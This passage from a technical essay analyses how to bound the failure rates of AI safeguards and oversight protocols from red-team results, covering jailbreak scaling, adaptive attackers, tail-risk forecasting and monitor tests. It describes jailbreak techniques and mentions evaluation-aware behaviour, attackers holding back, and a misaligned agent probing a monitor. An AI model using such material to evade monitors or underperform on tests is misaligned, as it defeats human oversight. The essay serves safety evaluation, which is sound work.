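because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this 95% upper bound the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reading reports of operations with no complications. Kaur applies the same calculation to AI. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the size of a widely used benchmark called AdvBench, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or one in 174.

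A system that fails on one prompt in 1,000 would pass a 520-prompt test 59% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, or about 30,000 if the system fails on one prompt in 10,000.

The 0.57% upper bound applies only to the protocol's failure rate against the test attacker, on prompts drawn the same way as in the test. It does not bound the worst-case risk, because a better attacker might succeed every time against a protocol that stopped 520 attempts in a row.

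### When attempts are not independent

Test prompts often come in families, such as variations on one template, and a system that resists one member of a family will probably resist the others. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the average size of a family and ρ is the correlation between results within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.57% to about 2%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and prefers to model the correlation directly.

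The outside test of Anthropic's monitor for programming agents ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. If all 720 attempts were independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be 0.42%. With a correlation of 0.1 within scenarios, it would be about 0.8%. If the ten runs of a scenario always had the same result, there would effectively be only 72 trials, and the bound would be 4.1%.

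The unit a report counts also matters. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, a 2023 model, reported harmful behaviour on four of 328 prompts. Kaur points out that the company sampled five answers per prompt, or 1,640 in total, but the card counted only prompts. Those counts give a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can produce a harmful answer. Readers can't use the published figures to work out the share of answers that are harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

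Attempts by a skilled attacker depend on each other even more, because the attacker learns from each one. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred probes, choosing each based on the last, has run one trial. Another trial would require starting again with a different person or random seed and no shared information. Treating the hundred failed probes as independent trials gives an upper bound of 3% on the chance that the next probe succeeds. Treating them as one failed campaign gives an upper bound of 95% on the chance that the next campaign succeeds, and five failed campaigns lower it only to 45%.

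The rule of three uses only the number of trials, so it gives a failed campaign by an expert the same weight as one by a beginner. The expert's failure can still be good evidence, but giving it more weight requires some information about how often expert campaigns find a weakness when there is one.

### How much evidence a failed campaign carries

Kaur's measure compares two hypotheses, that the system is unsafe and that its risk is acceptable. Let q₁ be the probability that one run of a test procedure finds a failure in an unsafe system, and q₀ the probability that it finds one in an acceptable system. (Even an acceptable system may fail occasionally, and a grader may record failures that didn't happen.) If n independent runs find nothing, the likelihood ratio is

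Λ = [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]^n.

The new odds that the system is unsafe are the earlier odds multiplied by Λ. Kaur measures the strength of the evidence in bits, where each bit halves the odds.

Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, which is 3.17 bits of evidence that the system is acceptable. Someone who thought the system equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable should now put the probability that it is unsafe at 10%. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable systems, the ratio for one failure is 0.1/0.15, or two thirds, and five failed campaigns provide only 2.92 bits. The values of q₁ and q₀ in the table are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements of real procedures.

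| Procedure that found nothing | q₁ | q₀ | Evidence | Odds of "unsafe" divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 520 fixed prompts | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.38 bits | 1.3 |
| One campaign | 90% | 10% | 3.17 bits | 9 |
| Five campaigns | 90% | 10% | 15.85 bits | 59,049 |
| Five campaigns | 90% | 85% | 2.92 bits | 7.6 |

A fixed prompt set with the rates in the first row would need about 4,400 prompts to match one good campaign. A procedure that succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 90% of acceptable ones provides no evidence when it fails, so a high attack success rate alone does not make a procedure informative.

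The amount of evidence needed depends on how harmful a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as harmful as delaying an acceptable one, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, a developer should release only when Λ is 0.01 or less. Three failed campaigns of the better kind meet this standard. With fixed prompts, it takes 915 clean results to distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, and about 92,000 to distinguish 0.01% from 0.005%.

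The same measure applies to the test of Anthropic's monitor. Attacks in that test succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with the safeguards off. At that rate, and if the 720 attempts were independent, an agent with no monitor would have had about a 52% chance of a perfect score. The perfect score is therefore less than one bit of evidence that the monitor works.

The significance of a single successful attack depends on the claim being tested. If the test is meant to tell whether a system fails on 1% or 0.5% of prompts, one failure in 520 still favours the lower rate, because we would expect about five failures at the higher rate. But if the claim is that no attack in a class works, one reproducible success refutes it. Refuting that claim usually matters more for worst-case risk, because an attacker who has found a working attack can repeat it.

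### Positive controls

To estimate q₁, testers need a positive control, a case known to contain the weakness or ability they are looking for. They run the full procedure on it without telling the attacker where the weakness is, and record how often the attacker finds it. Medicine has the same problem with side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone reading a report of no adverse events to ask how thorough the detection methods were, as well as how many patients took part and for how long.

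A control also needs enough runs to estimate q₁ precisely. If the attacker finds the known weakness in nine of ten campaigns, the best estimate of q₁ is 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. If q₁ is actually 55% and q₀ is still 10%, a failed campaign against the real system provides about one bit of evidence instead of 3.17.

A harder problem is that the control may not resemble the weakness that matters. In the earlier example, the protocol stopped nearly all attacks of types 1 and 2 but missed 60% of type 3. An attacker that never tries type 3 could still find a planted type 1 weakness in 90% of control runs. If it then failed against the real protocol, that would be good evidence that there is no type 1 weakness, but no evidence about type 3. The value of q₁ depends on both the procedure and the kind of weakness, and a planted weakness may be easier to find than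 a natural one.

Kaur notes that if the system under test behaves differently when it detects an evaluation, a rate measured on the control will overstate how much evidence a clean result provides. The same would be true if the test attacker tried hard on the control but held back on the real protocol.

q₀ is even harder to estimate, because testers must know that a system is acceptable before they can measure how often the procedure succeeds against it. An upper bound on q₀ is enough for a cautious calculation, since a higher q₀ always makes a failed attack weaker evidence.

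Kaur proposes that anyone reporting a clean result should state

- the type of harm and the threat model
- the procedure, and whether a trial is a prompt or a campaign
- the exact numbers of independent trials and failures, with the number of answers sampled per prompt
- the correlation between related trials, and an upper bound that allows for it
- q₁ and the control used to measure it, q₀ or a limit on it, and the resulting likelihood ratio
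- how the test inputs differ from those expected in use.

Testers already have most of this information, but q₁ requires an extra experiment. Among nine public disclosures by AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact counts of both failures and trials for a harm rate, and none that described how the trials depended on one another.

### Forecasting from near misses

A record of successes and failures doesn't show which failed attacks nearly worked. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a query once may give a harmful answer on the thousandth try. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour the query's elicitation probability. They use the highest of these probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest one in a much larger deployment.

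Their method converts each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises with p and spreads out the very small probabilities. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, implies that for many distributions log S(ψ) is close to a straight line at high scores. This is the pattern of the Gumbel distribution, one of three forms that the maximum of a large sample can take. Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

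Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^(−6), and one in 1,000 has at least 10^(−4). For queries ten times as rare, the size of the exponent falls from 6 to 4, or to two thirds of its previous value. If this trend continues, each further tenfold step reduces it by the same proportion. The forecast is then about 10^(−2.7), or 0.2%, for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and about 10^(−1.8), or 1.7%, for the riskiest of 100,000. Both forecasts are much higher than the elicitation probability of any query in the test.

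To check such forecasts, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances, and put them to Claude models from 2024. They used tests of up to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. For a safety claim, forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than forecasts that are too high. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the data.

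The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The main experiments also measured the probability of one particular sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment that sampled full answers, the forecasts anticipated 75% of the cases where no test query had an elicitation probability above 50% but some later query did.

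In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, estimating how likely a model was to begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. They trace the errors to three causes. Random variation in the ten highest scores tends to make forecasts slightly too high, which fits the tendency to overestimate that Jones and colleagues saw. If the tail curves instead of following a straight line, the forecast can be too high or too low. If deployment includes a rare, risky kind of input that the test missed, the forecast will be too low.

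The last of these is the most serious for worst-case estimates. As Schwarzer and Niekum explain, if a model's scores on common inputs are poor predictors of its scores on rare ones, no forecasting method that uses only the common inputs can succeed. They propose changing the model instead, by training it until the forecast from a small sample matches the scores in a larger one. In their two main experiments, a password-guarding game and a simulated maze with traps, this training reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60.

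Jones and colleagues assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries and that attackers do not adapt. Their "worst query" is therefore the most successful of n random draws from one generator of attacks. An attacker who adjusts each query after seeing the last answer isn't drawing at random, and may find in a hundred tries an attack that billions of random draws would miss. For example, no one could have forecast the search attack's success from the fixed attacks that never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini.

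This makes the method better suited to threats such as a large population of ordinary users, or an AI agent that sometimes makes a dangerous mistake unintentionally. Jones and colleagues also point out that deliberately searching for failures has the opposite drawback, since it can find cases too rare to arise in normal use. If the threat model includes an attacker who also searches for failures, those cases belong in the worst-case estimate. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) deals with the related problem of forecasting success over many attempts at the same question, using only a few attempts per question.

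### Importance sampling

Forecasts of this kind require good estimates of very small probabilities. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 50,000 tries, simple sampling takes 50,000 answers on average to find one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number of answers needed with importance sampling, an established technique for studying rare events. They make a deliberately unsafe version of the model, sample answers from it, and correct for its higher rate of harmful answers.

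The correction gives each harmful answer x the weight

(probability of x under the original model) / (probability of x under the unsafe version).

Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful answer with probability 20%, and the original gives it with probability 0.002%, or one in 50,000. The answer's weight is then 0.0001. In 1,000 samples from the unsafe version, the answer appears about 200 times. Adding up the weights gives 0.02, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.002%, the original model's probability.

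Angell and colleagues create the unsafe version by shifting the model's internal activity towards harmful answers, then tune it to stay close enough to the original for the weights to be stable. Their estimates matched those from simple sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

They also measured how much testing only one answer per request can miss, using 313 undisguised harmful requests. The table's middle column is based on one answer per request, generated by taking the model's most likely next word at each step. The last column is based on 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request.

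| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 answers each |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These are small models, and the rise from 1.6% to 74% means that Llama-3.1-8B has a small but nonzero probability of answering most of the harmful requests, not that it usually answers them. The last column is also very sensitive to mistakes by the judge, which was also a model. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would report at least one harmful answer for 63% of requests even if every answer were harmless. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges are fallible. Agreement between importance sampling and simple sampling doesn't rule out these mistakes, because both methods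 used the same judge.

Small changes in wording made a large difference. The researchers had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in eight million to 28%. A precise estimate of the risk from one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who can choose the wording.

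They then used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. However, they split the reworded requests at random, so nearly every original request had rewordings in both groups. The test shows that the method can predict the risk of new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than predicting the risk of a new kind of request.

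The method can miss harmful answers that the unsafe version rarely gives. In theory, the estimate is correct on average as long as the unsafe version can produce every harmful answer that the original can. But suppose half of the original's risk comes from a kind of answer that the unsafe version gives once in a million samples. A run of 1,000 samples will almost certainly miss it, and the estimate will be about half the true risk, with no sign of the error in the data.

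Importance sampling could also help test a monitor that is a language model, since its verdict on the same action may vary between runs. Testers could estimate how often it would approve a particular harmful action, even if it did so only once in 10,000 runs. They would need access to the monitor's weights, and they would still have to find the action it is most likely to approve.

### The CLEVER score

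In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) tried to use extreme-value theory to estimate worst-case robustness without an attacker. They wanted to know the smallest change to an image that would make a classifier mislabel it. An attack gives only an upper limit on the size of that change, so they designed their CLEVER score to estimate a lower limit.

The score depends on how steeply the margin between two labels can change. Let g be the margin by which the right label beats a wrong one, and L the steepest slope of that margin within a chosen distance of the image. Within that distance, no change smaller than g/L can put the wrong label ahead. For example, if the margin is 2 and the steepest slope is 10, no change smaller than 0.2 can do so. This would be a certified bound if L were known, but finding the steepest slope of a large network is as hard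 as many other worst-case problems.

Weng and colleagues estimated L by sampling. They computed the slope at 1,024 random points around the image, kept the steepest, and repeated this 500 times. They then fitted a reverse Weibull distribution, another of the three forms that maxima can take, to the 500 results. This distribution has a highest possible value, which they used as their estimate of L. The distribution fitted the samples well for nearly all images, according to standard statistical tests.

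For two of the three large classifiers they tested, the score was below the size of change an attack needed for at least 96% of images, as a lower limit should be. For the third, Inception-v3, the score was too high for up to 25% of images, depending on the attack and the target label, because an attack had succeeded with a smaller change. The researchers noted that the differences were small, but a certified bound would never be larger than a change that succeeded.

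*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) used another case of gradient masking to show that the error could be unlimited. In its example, each pixel's brightness is rounded to one of 255 levels before the image reaches a classifier with no defence. The rounding function is shaped like a staircase, flat everywhere except at the edges of the steps, and random points almost never land exactly on an edge. Every sampled slope is therefore zero, and CLEVER rates the classifier as extremely robust, although the rounding has barely changed how it responds to an attack.

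CLEVER's theory excludes functions with sudden jumps, so Goodfellow also replaced each jump with a steep ramp. The new function meets the theory's conditions, and narrowing the ramps makes the chance of sampling one as small as desired. Computer rounding errors can accidentally have a similar effect. Goodfellow points out that an estimate of a bound is not a bound. Someone who gets a good score can't tell from it whether the classifier is robust or the method has failed.

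Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that evaluators are supposed to know how the classifier works, so they can ignore the rounding step when they calculate slopes. With this correction, rounding the pixels somewhat lowered the scores of a large image classifier instead of raising them. The reply deals with the rounding problem, which Goodfellow had already accepted that a user who knew about it could work around. But the score now depends on the evaluator noticing every processing step that hides a slope, and CLEVER was supposed to remove the dependence on the tester's skill.

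Randomized smoothing also relies on random samples, yet it produces a valid certificate with a known chance of error. Smoothing estimates an average, the share of noisy copies that get a certain label, while CLEVER estimates a maximum. Random samples can bound the average of a yes-or-no result for any classifier, because a region too small to show up in the samples is also too small to change the average much. That region can still contain the maximum, so estimating a maximum requires an assumption about the unsampled part, such as the straight line in the forecasts by Jones and colleagues or the reverse Weibull distribution in CLEVER. A good fit to the samples supports this assumption only where there are samples.

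### Attacks outside the sample

Testers can still use a test result to bound a different attacker's success rate if they can limit how much that attacker differs from the test attacker. Suppose the real attacker is never more than M times as likely as the test attacker to use any given attack. The real attacker's success rate is then at most M times the test attacker's. If 520 independent attempts all failed, the upper bound of 0.57% on the test attacker's success rate becomes 5.7% for a real attacker with M = 10. Once M reaches about 175, the bound is 100% and therefore uninformative.

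In the earlier example, the test attacker used type 3 in 1% of attempts, and the protocol failed 2.35% of the time overall. For an attacker that uses only type 3, M = 100, so the calculation gives a limit of 235%, which is uninformative because a failure rate can't exceed 100%. The protocol's true failure rate against this attacker is 60%.

M is hard to estimate for real attackers. Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful prompts with about 9,000 ordinary user queries. The benchmark prompts covered a narrow range, separate from the user queries, and were more than three times as similar to each other as to those queries. The comparison does not measure how close the benchmarks are to real attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to determine this.

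M is infinite for an attack that the test attacker never uses. If a protocol is vulnerable only to such an attack, the upper bound from the rule of three will approach zero as trials accumulate, but anyone who knows the attack can still defeat the protocol.

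## How attack success changes with skill, attempts and computing power

A run of failed attacks lets testers estimate an upper bound on the success rate of only the attacker who made them. Testers also want to know how well a more skilled attacker would do, or the same attacker with more attempts or computing power. If the success rate rises along a regular curve as these increase, testers can measure the lower part of the curve and extrapolate. Researchers have fitted such curves mostly to jailbreaks of chatbots, which are easier to repeat thousands of times than attacks on a full oversight protocol.

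### Attackers and targets of different ability

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairings of an attacking model with a target model, using 22 attackers and 29 targets, including closed models from 2025 such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models with safety training usually refuse to help with red-teaming, so a poor result could mean the attacker was unwilling rather than unable. The researchers therefore trained the attackers further to stop them from refusing, which changed their general ability very little. The attackers used up to four published methods on 50 harmful requests, with about 25 attempts at each, and a separate judge model scored every answer.

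The researchers measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subject areas. An attacker's average success rate rose almost in a straight line with its score (the rank correlation was above 0.84). Scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy correlated more strongly with attack success than scores in science and mathematics, perhaps because these attacks rely on persuasion. The highest success rate that any attacker reached against a given target fell slowly as the target's score rose to 62%, the strongest attacker's score, and quickly beyond that.

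To describe a single target, they defined the capability gap between an attacker with score s_a and a target with score s_t as

δ = logit(s_a) − logit(s_t), where logit(s) = log(s/(1 − s)).

They then fitted a straight line,

logit(success rate) = kδ + b,

which becomes an S-shaped curve when converted back to percentages. For Llama 3.3 70B, which scores about 60%, k is 1.54 and b is 1.23. The curve gives an attacker scoring 20% a success rate of about 18%, an attacker scoring 30% a rate of 33%, and an attacker scoring 62% a rate of 80%. An evaluator who had only the weakest of these attackers would report a fairly robust target, when the low figure mostly reflected the attacker's limits.

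The same problem affects comparisons over time. If a company tests every new release with the same attacker, the success rate will tend to fall as the releases become more capable, even if an up-to-date attacker would succeed as often as before. Using a better judge inside the attack did not make up for a weak attacker. It improved the choice of top-ranked attempt but hardly changed how often at least one of the 25 attempts worked.

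### Outliers and the forecast for human testers

Four early Llama models were much more robust than their scores would suggest. When attacker and target have equal scores, the fitted curves give a success rate of about 94% against Qwen2.5-7B and about 2% against Llama 2 7B, although the Llama 2 curve fits poorly. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that the Llama 2 models refused too readily, sometimes rejecting harmless requests, and that Llama 3 8B was adversarially trained. Later Llama models followed the general trend. A low success rate can therefore reflect a strong defence rather than a weak attack, but a tester needs attackers of several ability levels to tell which.

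The researchers also forecast how often human red-teamers would succeed against future models. They assumed that a human attacker scores 89.8% on MMLU-Pro and that existing automated attacks are representative of human attacks. Under these assumptions, the human success rate would decline steadily once models pass human-level scores.

This forecast depends heavily on how the gap is defined. Panfilov and colleagues tried four definitions, and the logarithm of the ratio of the two scores fitted the data about as well as the logit definition. With the ratio, a human scoring 89.8% can fall no further behind a perfect model than log(0.898/1), or −0.11. This is so much smaller than the gaps in the experiments that the forecast would barely decline. The logit gap grows without limit as a model's score approaches 100%. The researchers preferred the logit definition because they expected it to work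 better near the top of the scale, but they had few models there to test it on. Their curves also explained only 29% to 47% of the variation in success against o3, o3-mini, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 59% to 82% for most other targets.

A multiple-choice score is also a rough measure of a person's skill at attacking. Panfilov and colleagues note that people reuse tricks across harmful requests, which their automated attackers did not do. The forecast is a good reason to doubt that future failures by human testers will show a model is robust, but it doesn't show when those failures will begin.

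A supervised model may be more capable than its overseer. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) used Elo ratings, a system from chess, to rate models as overseers and as adversaries in four games. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 points in general ability if overseers supervised slightly stronger models that then supervised still stronger ones. In chess, the stronger player would be expected to score about ten points in 11 games at that gap. The estimated success rates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for a game of hidden roles, 10.0% for finding hidden flaws in code and 9.4% for a simulated escape attempt, and they were lower when the overseen system was stronger. Adversaries gained more from general ability than overseers did in the code game, while in debate the judge improved with general ability and the debaters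 did not. How fast a protocol's failure rate grows with the attacker's ability therefore depends on the task, and a curve from one kind of oversight may not fit another.

### Repeated attempts

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, sent 159 harmful requests to chatbots up to 10,000 times each, with small random alterations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, gave harmful answers to 0.6% of the unaltered requests on a single try. With altered versions, it did so for 41% of requests within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. For many models, the success rate after N attempts, ASR(N), roughly followed a power law:

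−log ASR(N) = aN^(−b).

Under this law, multiplying the number of attempts by ten always divides −log ASR(N) by the same factor. For a curve through the 41% and 78% figures, that factor is about 1.9, so the predicted success rate is 62% at 1,000 attempts and 88% at 100,000. Hughes and colleagues used the first 1,000 attempts to forecast the success rate after 7,200 to 10,000 attempts, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models with the highest final success rates.

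The power law is surprising because the chance of repeated failure on a single request should fall exponentially, which is much faster. If each attempt succeeds with a fixed probability p, the chance of N failures in a row is (1 − p)^N. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed that individual requests follow this pattern. The power law comes from averaging over requests of very different difficulty. The table shows the effect for three invented requests, with success probabilities of 10%, 1% and 0.1% per attempt.

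| Attempts | Chance of no success, p = 10% | Chance of no success, p = 1% | Chance of no success, p = 0.1% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% | 96.3% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% | 74.8% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 37% | 90% | 42.4% |
| 1,000 | almost 0% | under 0.01% | 37% | 12.3% |
| 10,000 | almost 0% | almost 0% | under 0.01% | 0.0015% |

The average falls slowly up to 1,000 attempts because harder requests remain after attacks succeed on the easier ones. Beyond that point no harder requests are left, and the average drops sharply. The power law can continue indefinitely only if the collection contains ever harder requests in the right proportion. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the density of requests with success probability p must behave like p^(b−1) near zero. Llama 3 8B was an exception in the 2024 data. Success rose faster than a power law because attacks succeeded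 on every request within the permitted attempts, so no hard requests remained to slow the rise.

Knowing how much requests vary in difficulty makes it possible to forecast attack success from fewer attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* assumes that success probabilities across requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between zero and one. Using 100 attempts per request, its method forecast success after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for a simpler method. The paper also compares two attacks on GPT-4.1 mini. The attack with the lower success rate on a single attempt had the higher success rate by the fifteenth, so ranking the attacks by one attempt would have misidentified the stronger one for an adversary who makes many attempts.

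Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law. In tests on open models with three to nine billion parameters, the exponent b kept growing with the number of attempts. A power law fitted to few attempts therefore underestimates success over more attempts, and the larger errors in the 2024 forecasts were also underestimates. Biroli's own method extrapolated from 100 altered versions of each request to 10,000, and its estimate of the share of unbroken requests was off by a factor of about 1.2 on two models. The beta method was off by factors of 1.7 and 1.9. Both methods assume independent attempts, and neither covers an attacker who learns from failure.

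More attempts also give the grader more chances to make a mistake. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports an experiment in which unchanged requests were sent repeatedly. The success rate was 100% when the grader counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, and 50% when a stricter model judged the content. An informal check by hand put it at 42%. When the measured success rate rises with the number of attempts, part of the rise may therefore come from accumulated grading errors.

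### Attackers that learn between attempts

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) tested attackers that see how each earlier attempt failed. Its benchmark has 21 scenarios in which an attacking model tries to make a defending model break a rule, for example by revealing a password or approving a paper on false authority. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and keeps its memory of earlier rounds, while the defender starts each round without any. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in a total of 945 contests. The table gives the share of contests that the attacker had won by each round.

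| Round | Claude Opus 4.6 defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini 2.5 Pro defending | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

A test that stopped after one round would have found almost no successful attacks, and success was still rising when the contests ended. In a smaller experiment with three scenarios, all attackers had 15 attempts. Those that could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, while those that couldn't won none of 36. The number of attempts therefore doesn't fully describe an attacker's budget. In another experiment, the attacker's success rate fell from 57% to 31% when the defender also remembered earlier rounds, with the attacker's instructions unchanged.

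The three attackers' success differed more than their general ability would suggest. Claude Opus 4.6 won 53 of its 315 contests as attacker, Gemini 2.5 Pro won 38, and GPT-5.4 won 17, although it is newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Unlike Panfilov and colleagues, Jain and colleagues did not remove the attackers' refusals, and they warn that refusals limit what attackers find. A capability curve fitted to attackers that don't refuse could therefore overestimate how thoroughly an ordinary safety-trained model has tested a protocol.

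### What an attack costs

Two attacks with the same number of attempts can require very different amounts of computation. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) count the arithmetic operations in each attack, including those needed to run the target and the judge. Running a model with N parameters on L tokens takes about 2NL operations. Their risk–compute curves show how the share of harmful requests on which an attack has succeeded changes with the average computation used per request. The amount of computation at which a curve reaches 50% is a single measure of how much the attack requires.

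The study compared Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with a version that had extra safety training. It used three attacks, each with ten steps per request. One uses gradients to search for text that works, another has a model rewrite the request after each failure, and the third draws on fixed templates. The table gives the amount of computation in trillions of operations.

| Attack | Success, original | Success, safety-trained | Cost of 50% success, original | Cost of 50% success, safety-trained |
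|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 36% | 67% | not reached | 189.0 |
| Rewriting by a model | 98% | 75% | 31.3 | 44.8 |
| Fixed templates | 86% | 83% | 21.2 | 24.5 |

Safety training would appear to nearly double the risk if a tester used only gradient search, but to reduce it if the tester used only rewriting. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the reversal to the training, which used attacks in ordinary language, unlike the strings that gradient search produces. An attacker free to choose one of the three attacks would succeed 98% of the time against the original and 83% against the safety-trained version. This favours the safety-trained version, but both figures are lower bounds on the worst case, and another attack could reverse the order again. The order also changed with the budget under the rewriting attack, where the original was more robust at small budgets but less robust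 at larger ones.

Comparing how much computation attacks need requires care when the targets differ in size. Gradient search took 20 times as much computation to reach 50% success against a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as against a half-billion-parameter one. Each step of the search runs the target many times, and the larger model takes about 15 times as much computation to run, so most of the increase came from the extra computation per step. The attacker needed only slightly more steps. The computation needed for the template attack rose only by a factor of 2.8, and its success rate after ten steps barely fell, from 99% to 94%.

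### Whether to ask what is possible or what it costs

Nasr and colleagues ask whether any strong attacker with a large budget can defeat a defence. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that real adversaries weigh the resources an attack needs against its reward, so a defender should aim to make attacks need more resources than they are worth. They borrow the idea of a work factor from cryptography, where designers judge a cipher by the effort needed to break it. In their view, defences had looked stronger than they were because evaluators assumed that every query used the same resources. This explains only part of the problem, because the original tests had often used fixed attacks or attacks that ignored the defence, while Nasr and colleagues used attacks adapted to it.

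Let R*(P, B) be the highest failure rate of protocol P against any attacker with a budget of at most B. Nasr and colleagues estimate it at a large B, while a risk–compute curve estimates it from small budgets upwards. Each measured curve covers only the attacks in the test, so it can lie below the true function. The budget at which it reaches 50% success is likewise only an upper limit on what the best attacker would need.

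How much a successful attack costs is the right question when each success does limited harm, the attacker must pay again for the next one, and the defender is choosing between imperfect defences. An operator trying to deter fraud, for example, may be satisfied if each attempt costs more than it earns. Whether an attack can succeed at all is the better question when a single success would be disastrous, or when there is no reliable upper limit on the attacker's budget.

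It is also more appropriate when an attacker can reuse a successful attack, because the effort of finding it is then spread over many uses. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful attack sequences, which worked again in 67% of trials against the model they had originally defeated but in only 12% of trials against other models. An attacker may therefore have to find a new attack when the target changes.

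A misaligned agent inside a company is probably limited less by computing power, which the company pays for, than by the number of attempts it can make before someone notices. If a protocol shuts the agent down after one detected attempt, the agent's success rate on its first attempt is more relevant than its rate after 15 rounds. This holds only if the agent can't practise beforehand on a copy of the monitor or learn about it in some other way.

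### Why a new kind of attack breaks a fitted curve

A fitted curve estimates what known methods would achieve with more skill, attempts or computation. A new method changes the success probabilities behind the curve, and data from the old method cannot be used to predict that change. If a new method raised the success probability of the hardest request in the earlier example from 0.1% to 10%, the average chance of failure after 100 attempts would drop from 42% to 12%, a level that previously took 1,000 attempts.

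Hughes and colleagues saw a similar jump when they combined repeated sampling with another published technique. The number of attempts needed to reach 74% success against Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 6,000 to 274. A defender who had limited users to 1,000 attempts based on the original curve would have lost most of the expected protection.

Capability curves can fail in the same way. Panfilov and colleagues found that stronger attack methods shifted their curves, allowing an attacker to succeed against targets further above its own level. They also warn that a weak model trained specifically to attack could do much better than expected from its general score, although existing attackers of this kind often transfer poorly to newer targets. The attackers that beat KataGo are an extreme case. They lost to amateurs at ordinary Go, so a curve based on playing strength would have given them almost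 no chance.

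## Experiments on bringing out an attacker's full ability

When testers use a general-purpose model as the attacker, it may perform well below its ability. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the full ability it has, by prompting, tools or training. Let â be the model as the testers ran it, and â⁺ the same model attacking as well as it can. The attacker gap then has two parts:

R*(P) − R(P, â) = [R*(P) − R(P, â⁺)] + [R(P, â⁺) − R(P, â)].

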